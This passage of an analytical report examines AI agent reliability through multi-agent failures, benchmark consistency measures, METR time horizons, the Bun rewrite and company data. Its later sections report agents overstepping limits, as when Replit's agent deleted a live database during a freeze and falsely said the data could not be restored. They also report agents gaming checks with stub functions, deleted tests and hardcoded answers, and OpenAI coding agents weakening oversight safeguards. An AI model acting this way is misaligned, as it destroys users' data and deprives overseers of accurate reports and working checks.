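The last column shows the spread of errors, which the researchers estimated from the extra work that coordination failures caused in the records of the runs. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. When the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the estimated spread of errors did not significantly predict success.

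Teams in which agents or a coordinator reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. But checking hardly raised average success, because coordination used computing that a single agent could spend on the task.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 35% to 63%. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In a planning test based on Minecraft, success fell from 57% for a single agent to between 17% and 35% for the teams. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was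 instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues treat this threshold as fairly well supported, but the statistical term behind it weakened when they accounted for similarities among tasks in the same benchmark. There were also exceptions, such as a test of office tasks on which decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time.

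The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which leaves little for each member of a team. A company that paid for far more computing might get better results, as Anthropic's engineer did with the video game program. The two software benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each, so their individual results are imprecise.

### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records from seven popular multi-agent scaffolds, with six experts helping to identify the causes of failure. It sorts the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports the shares from an early version of the study: 42% of failures came from how the system was specified, 37% from poor coordination between agents, and 21% from missing or inadequate checks.

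*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view.

A team of agents that belong to different people can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information and lists problems such as delegating work and then not using the result.

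Cemri and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that improving the underlying models "will be insufficient" to prevent all 14 kinds of failure. They compare teams of agents with human organisations, which can fail badly even when every member is capable. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that stronger models can make matters worse, because their explanations are more persuasive and other agents defer to an early mistake instead of correcting it.

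If poor organisation causes many of the failures, a developer can either organise the team better or use a single agent. Using a single agent has become more attractive as such agents have improved.

### Removing parts as models improve

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested how much of an elaborate scaffold still helps. Their agents built machine-learning programs for data-science competitions, where a medal requires beating most of the human entrants. Scaffolds for this work had come to include search procedures, memory systems and teams of specialist agents. The researchers rebuilt the main types of scaffolding in one code base and compared them using the same model, hardware and amount of time.

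The largest gain came from letting the model open files and run commands instead of only writing code for the scaffold to run. Once the model could do this, the choice of search procedure made no significant difference. The researchers then removed the search procedure and let one agent work for 24 hours in a single session. This agent won medals more often than any agent with a prescribed search.

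On 14 tasks, this simple agent won medals 55.7% of the time when it worked alone, 45.2% when it could delegate work to helpers, and 52.4% when three copies worked separately on the same machine. When the three copies could also send one another messages, the rate was 33.3%. The parallel copies produced some better programs, but the system was worse at picking the best one to submit.

On 30 tasks, the simple agent did as well as or better than four elaborate published scaffolds with every leading model. With GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, it won medals 62.5% of the time, against 47.1% for the best of the four. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate scaffolds did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The simple agent still had a scaffold, which reported the time and computing power left, ran jobs in the background and prompted the agent to continue whenever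 it stopped.

Anthropic's engineer saw a similar change between two versions of one model. With Opus 4.5, he no longer needed the fresh starts that Sonnet 4.5 had required. With Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. Removing the planner, however, led to programs with fewer features. The reviewer had become an unnecessary expense for work that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it remained useful on the hardest parts. In a music production program the agents built, it found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

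These few runs, judged by one person, suggest that individual parts of a scaffold can become unnecessary, not that scaffolds will disappear. Each part makes up for something the developer assumes the model can't do, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such assumptions "can go stale as models improve". A developer who never removes parts may end up with a scaffold like CORE-Agent, which was worse than the alternative for the newest model.

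General improvements to a scaffold can also be hard to detect. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Brilliantov and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold, on 50 tasks with one fixed model. They found no statistically significant improvement across the releases.

### Gains that persist

Other experiments found sizeable gains with strong models. In *HarnessX* (2026), a model repeatedly revised another agent's scaffold after studying its failures. The weakest model gained most, but GPT-5.4 also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 45.5% to 63.6% after three rounds. Two rounds later its score had fallen to 50.9%, so reporting only the best round makes the method look more dependable than it was. *HarnessFlow* (2026) searched for better scaffolds in a similar way and, with GPT-5.4, averaged 2.7 points above Claude Code across three benchmarks.

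The results may conflict less than they seem to, because these methods fit a scaffold to a particular kind of task. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold improved in this way raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average success on programming, web and office tasks from 72.4% to 80.8%. Removing its skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of job, lowered the average by 5.3 points, while removing its scripts lowered it by 3.7 and removing changes to the general prompts lowered it by 1.5. Much of the gain thus seems to come from information about the work, as it did with Amazon's notes on failing tools. A better model won't necessarily have that information, such as which of a company's databases is out of date.

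A scaffold can also make an agent more consistent without making it more capable. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) tested a method for improving scaffolds automatically, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the full method, the agent solved 73% of one set of tasks at least once in four attempts and 51% in all four. Without the method's handbook and its records of how earlier scaffolds had performed, the first figure was 72%, but the second fell to 43%.

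### What has to stay outside the model

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* distinguishes parts of the software that make up for a model's weaknesses, and tend to become unnecessary, from parts that organise the work, such as separate roles and a limited context for each agent. The need for the second kind doesn't obviously depend on how strong the model is. Any job longer than the context window needs some record outside it, however well the model reasons. But fewer jobs exceed a larger window, and Brilliantov and colleagues found that separate roles no longer helped their strongest models, so some of the organising parts may also prove temporary.

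The case for keeping permissions outside the model is stronger, though it rests more on argument than on experiment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run destructive commands, but a rule that is only in the prompt works only if the model follows it. An agent can't delete a live database by mistake if it doesn't have the password. A better model would make such mistakes less often, but companies would probably also give it more to do. If an agent issues a disastrous command once in 100,000 actions, a company whose agents take a million actions a month should expect ten a month, or one a month with a model ten times as careful.

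The comparisons of scaffolds barely measure this benefit, because they mostly score finished tasks in disposable copies of a computer system. A permission check that blocked one disaster in 100,000 actions would not visibly change the average score. The check might even lower the score by blocking some harmless commands. Also, an agent that has to wait for a person's approval isn't working on its own.

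## Measurements of reliability over repeated runs

An average score can't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or every time on a few. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 90% of their attempts. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
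| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Agent A's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Agent B's is 90%, because its results on any one task never change.

The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this number over all tasks. It is 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always gets the same result on the same task, even if that result is failure. Agent A's score of 0.64 means that two runs of the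 same task end the same way 82% of the time.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would pass all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

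*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives similar figures for longer work. Of 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A scaffold with a good check could help most with the ten it solved only sometimes, by having the agent retry until its work passes. Retrying would probably do little for the five it never solved.

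### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure each of their four parts of reliability in several ways.

| Part | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs get the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's normal success remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
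| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how serious its violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

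Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways to imitate how people type. One version of a question about the population of France's capital begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" In other runs, the researchers disrupted a fifth of the tool calls with faults such as timeouts, or changed the names of data fields and the format of dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

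### Which parts have improved

Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. These findings come from the version of the paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated outcome consistency.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs differ more. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they failed them every time, so consistency is not always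 a good sign.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero where possible. Results still varied, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token a model chooses. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them with default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so using default settings may have hidden some progress in consistency.

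The score for rewording is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the rate on the originals. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the wording can change what the agent does. An airline's system allows only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases the request, while on the open web a slightly different reading of a question can start an entirely different search.

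Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed. Failing tools lowered nearly every score in the Amazon experiment, but the researchers there disrupted about twice as many calls, and some of their tools stayed broken. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one disrupted call in ten, or 2% of all calls, would then return an error to the agent. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with rare, brief faults, which are much easier to handle than those in the Amazon experiment.

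### Knowing when it has failed

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Its confidence may still not be useful. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which results to check. If a second agent with the same accuracy reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, its owner can accept the confident results and check the rest.

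Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The researchers measure it as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. They also use the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. Their version is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.97.

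Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, although agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved less clearly. On τ-bench it generally improved, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the results with the highest confidence gave no better accuracy than keeping results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only exceptions, and their gains were modest. On GAIA, most models could recognise their failures to some extent, but newer models were not noticeably better at it and some were worse.

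An agent with good calibration and poor discrimination may correctly estimate that it fails one time in ten without being able to identify which time. A company that wants to catch those failures has to check all the agent's work, which is only practical if checking takes little effort. An agent that can identify its likely failures can ask for help or try again, so discrimination affects how much human attention an agent needs even when its success rate stays the same.

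Safety also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer of the airline's rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The paper acknowledges several other limitations. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and its choice of measures is partly subjective. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy.

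Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, but changing the scaffold alone can change consistency, as it did in the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which might produce different results.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), show much faster progress. METR estimates an agent's horizons by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's success from how long a task takes skilled people.

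The table gives METR's initial estimates for three models. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on that model.

| Model | Estimate from | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

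In about a year, the 80% horizon roughly quadrupled and the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold. METR describes the long-run trends at the two levels as very similar, so the gap between these two increases may be partly noise. The 50% figure for Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and Cotra, who works there, gave the horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

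The trend has also sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days under the old method.

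*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding.

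### How far to trust the horizons

The speed of the trend is better established than any single time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

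Changing the tasks can change a model's time horizon considerably. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one early GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

The human times are uncertain even when METR has measured them. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But none of the changes it tested altered the doubling time by as much as 10%.

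Even a correctly measured doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose with length outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects the 80% horizons in particular. Their rise from 15 to 25 minutes was within the range where a small improvement can lengthen the horizon a lot, so it may represent less progress than the later rise to an hour.

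METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, rather than someone who already knows the code. METR found that horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but their lengths varied widely. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

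*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's data with work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from the data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation relies on a separate index of model capability, so it doesn't directly test METR's measurements, but a gap this large is a reason not to apply those measurements to everyday work.

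### Why the two sets of results differ

An 80% horizon measures average success at a given task length, not reliability over repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its pass^8 on them could be anywhere from 17%, if it has the same chance on every task, to 80%, if it always succeeds on some tasks and never on the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so an agent can become much more useful without scoring higher on reliability. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, it completes five times as many tasks, but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 because it used to fail predictably and its results are now unpredictable. If its chance then rises to 90%, consistency returns to 0.64. An agent that learns tasks one at a time, going straight from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding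 at it, has a consistency of 1 throughout.

The robustness scores also don't reflect gains in accuracy, because they are ratios. An agent that succeeds on 40% of original requests and 32% of reworded ones scores 0.8. If both rates double, the score is still 0.8, even though the agent now helps customers whose requests are worded unusually twice as often.

The overall score gives little weight to whether an agent succeeds every time. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency is only a third of the consistency score, or a ninth of the total. If an agent's outcome consistency rose from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by less than 0.06. Another two ninths depend on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, which someone who only wants the task done may not care about. Two more ninths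 come from the tests of tool failures and data formats, on which most models score close to the maximum.

METR's curves also suggest that horizons can grow rapidly while success rates on tasks of a given length improve more modestly. Based on the curves implied by the figures in the table, success on one-hour tasks rose from about 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 80% with Claude Opus 4.6. On 15-minute tasks, it rose from 80% to about 90%. A fifteenfold increase in the 50% horizon could therefore mean only that an agent fails half as often on short tasks. These estimates are rough, partly because they use METR's figures from before the March correction.

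The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Agents complete far more work than they did in early 2025 and fail less often on tasks of a given length. They have improved less at getting the same result every time and at recognising their failures, especially on open-ended tasks like GAIA's. The rising success rate matters more to a company that can check results cheaply, while the remaining failures, and knowing when they happen, matter more to one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

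### Whether greater capability is enough

An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy ensures reliability only when accuracy is close to perfect. Current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

The next table shows the range of reliability over repeated runs that is possible for a given average success rate. The low end of each range is for an agent with the same chance of success on every task, and the high end is for an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and never succeeds on the others.

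| Average success | Outcome consistency | Eight successes in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 1 | 0.4% to 50% |
| 75% | 0.25 to 1 | 10% to 75% |
| 90% | 0.64 to 1 | 43% to 90% |
| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 92% to 99% |

The average success rate gives almost no information about consistency when it is 50%, but almost completely determines it at 99%. The argument that capability is enough therefore becomes stronger as agents improve, but only for the tasks and conditions tested. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on clearly worded requests could succeed much less often on reworded ones, or make its few mistakes on the most expensive bookings.

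How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite making many mistakes, because programmers review the code these tools produce. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

Very high reliability is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. But Ord found that the length of that horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

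## Records of agents doing real work

Real projects can be far larger than benchmark tasks, and they test agents in the conditions where people would use them. In 2026, one engineer described how agents rewrote a program with more than half a million lines of code. OpenAI and Google also released data on how often agents complete work for the companies' own staff.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using agents to translate Bun, a large program he had written in the programming language Zig, into another language, Rust. Bun runs and packages JavaScript software, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program wastes memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program can crash. Rust prevents many of these bugs by releasing memory automatically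 or refusing to compile the faulty code. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

He spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, he set them to work on all 1,448 files, which contained 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote or repaired a piece of code, two reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections.

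The reviewers worked in separate conversations, saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a data channel but released the channel's memory before the library had finished with it. The library would then have released the same memory again. The code had compiled without errors, but a reviewer found the bug.

Some of the trouble came from how Sumner had organised the work. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to set aside or discard each other's unfinished changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked the agents to make all the code compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification,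 and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The agents then worked through Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and makes more than a million comparisons. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked that the tests were running before he accepted the new version.

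Sumner spent most of the 11-day run monitoring the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a recurring fault. He also read much of the old and new code side by side. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked before the translation but not after it), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the old code. Users may find more. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the instruction inside it, but the Rust version the agents chose drops that instruction from the build that users receive. One such instruction helped refresh web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' build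 but failed in the users'.

In another case, an agent had set a size to 64 as a stand-in for 2,048 and commented that a later phase would supply the proper value. The 64 stayed in the code, so large projects hit a limit on the number of file names Bun could store. Two reviewers and the whole test suite had missed the error.

The team has since run 11 rounds of automated security review and fed random inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the random inputs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. About 4% of its code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all of Rust's memory rules. Even so, Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

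### The old program as a check

A translated program is unusually easy to check because it should do what the original did. People had written Bun's tests before the agents started, so the tests did not reflect the agents' misunderstandings of the job. The tests were in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both versions. Where no test existed, a reviewer could compare the two versions of a file or run both programs on the same input.

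Comparing the translation with the old program can't reveal mistakes that both share. The agents copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and it caused a problem only under the new size limit. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so the success of the translation is weaker evidence of how well agents would build one.

Speed also helped, because the original had little time to change during the 11-day rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, as developers keep adding features to the original that the new version then has to match.

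### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. The table shows how often the agents completed tasks without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
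| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to test, so a task can be hard for agents even when there is a good way to check the result.

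The summary line of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) counts 75% of tasks as failures, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In September, Fortune (2026) reported earlier OpenAI data in which more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save a researcher hours, though the researcher has to be available to make the correction.

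OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Success rates could rise without any improvement if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, or understate the improvement if researchers give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found signs that individual users of Codex were assigning harder work. The share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

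A 46% success rate is too low for a company that wants to run an agent unsupervised, so Naam looks at the 80% horizon, using OpenAI's post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figure is consistent with the success rates on longer tasks. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, gives 36% at six hours, close to OpenAI's estimate of 35% for that range. The curve's 50% horizon is a little over two hours, so agents could do fairly long tasks about half the time but were dependable only on very short ones.

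Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and the process has not sped up significantly from end to end.

### The gap between benchmarks and company data

Naam estimates from benchmarks that the models behind the company data have 80% horizons of between six and seven hours. By his calculation, that is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times as long as those two horizons. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. He argues that benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work because they favour tidy tasks that a program can score.

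The direction of the gap is believable, but the two sides of the ratio measure different things. The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation that converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, into a time horizon. It is especially doubtful because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. A simpler estimate starts with METR's 80% horizon of about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and doubles it every 131 days, METR's estimated doubling time. That gives about three hours by September, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133.

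The companies' tasks may also include some that no agent could finish, for example because the request is too vague or the agent lacks access to a file it needs. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among critics' objections. Even a modest share of such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon.

Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest, because 0.8/0.85 is 0.94. On the curve implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 63 minutes, but the 94% horizon is less than five minutes. The impossible tasks would make the 80% horizon about 14 times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the agent could reach 80% only by succeeding at everything else, so it would have practically no 80% horizon.

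The measures of time and success also differ. METR timed people who were new to the projects, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a task it puts at 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers an hour. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if no one intervened, and a researcher may step in when the agent would have recovered on its own.

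The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore poor measures of how far off METR's results are. But knowing that some of the failures came from vague requests or missing files does little to help a company decide how much work it can hand over to agents. Such problems are part of the job, and a human colleague would often notice them and ask.

### Deleted databases and weakened safeguards

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. He described the episode in public posts as it happened.

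The agent later said it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an action, but empty results should have prompted it to check whether the data was still there. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent had access to live data while developing the application, so nothing in the software prevented it from deleting the data after reaching a wrong conclusion.

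The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything. Both measures work even if the model is wrong about the situation.

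The PocketOS accident in spring 2026 followed a similar course. The mismatch in login credentials was a sign that something was wrong, but the agent deleted data instead of asking which system it was working on. Again, the only safeguard was an instruction, and because the backups were gone too, PocketOS had no quick way to undo the deletion.

Backups that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage even if every other safeguard had failed.

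Long runs create problems that are harder to block with a single rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not detected, and the company paused access. According to OpenAI, the persistence that helps such a model solve difficult problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company added tests and began to monitor whole runs, which can reveal a harmful sequence of steps even when each step looks acceptable.

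Agents can also damage the checks themselves, so a check offers little protection against an agent that can edit it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an October 2026 incident report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

### Failures that nobody notices

Jason Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many supposedly successful long agent runs have failed without anyone noticing. In what he calls "silent failing", the agent gets a task wrong, reports success and moves on, and later work builds on the error. He lists ways agents make failed work appear to pass, such as deleting tests or writing the expected answers into the code.

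Even a small rate of silent failure can cause trouble in a long project. If 1% of tasks leave a hidden fault and the faults are independent, a project of 200 tasks has an 87% chance of containing at least one hidden fault.

Gorman recommends looking for such faults with mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately puts small errors into a program and runs its tests. In the Django example, the tester might restore the old dollar sign in one of the two validators. If every test still passed, the tests would also have missed an agent's failure to fix that validator. Gorman says mutation testing usually reveals a high probability that the code is broken without its owners realising.

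He gives no failure rates, and he runs a business that trains programmers, so he has some stake in the conclusion. But other evidence supports his account of how the failures happen. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the SWE-bench patches that passed the tests, and during the Bun project agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which Sumner noticed because he was watching.

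Gorman's best-known examples are a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long experiments. He says neither program worked. Cotra cites the same kinds of project as signs of progress because they would take people weeks or months. These views are compatible, because an agent can write most of a working browser and still produce something nobody could rely on.

Claude's 11-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem is a counterexample to Gorman's claim that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long runs by anybody, because Lean's checks would have caught any hidden error in the proof. But one successful proof doesn't show how often such a run would succeed. Gorman's argument is much stronger for ordinary software, where tests cover only some of what a program should do.

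### What published cases leave out
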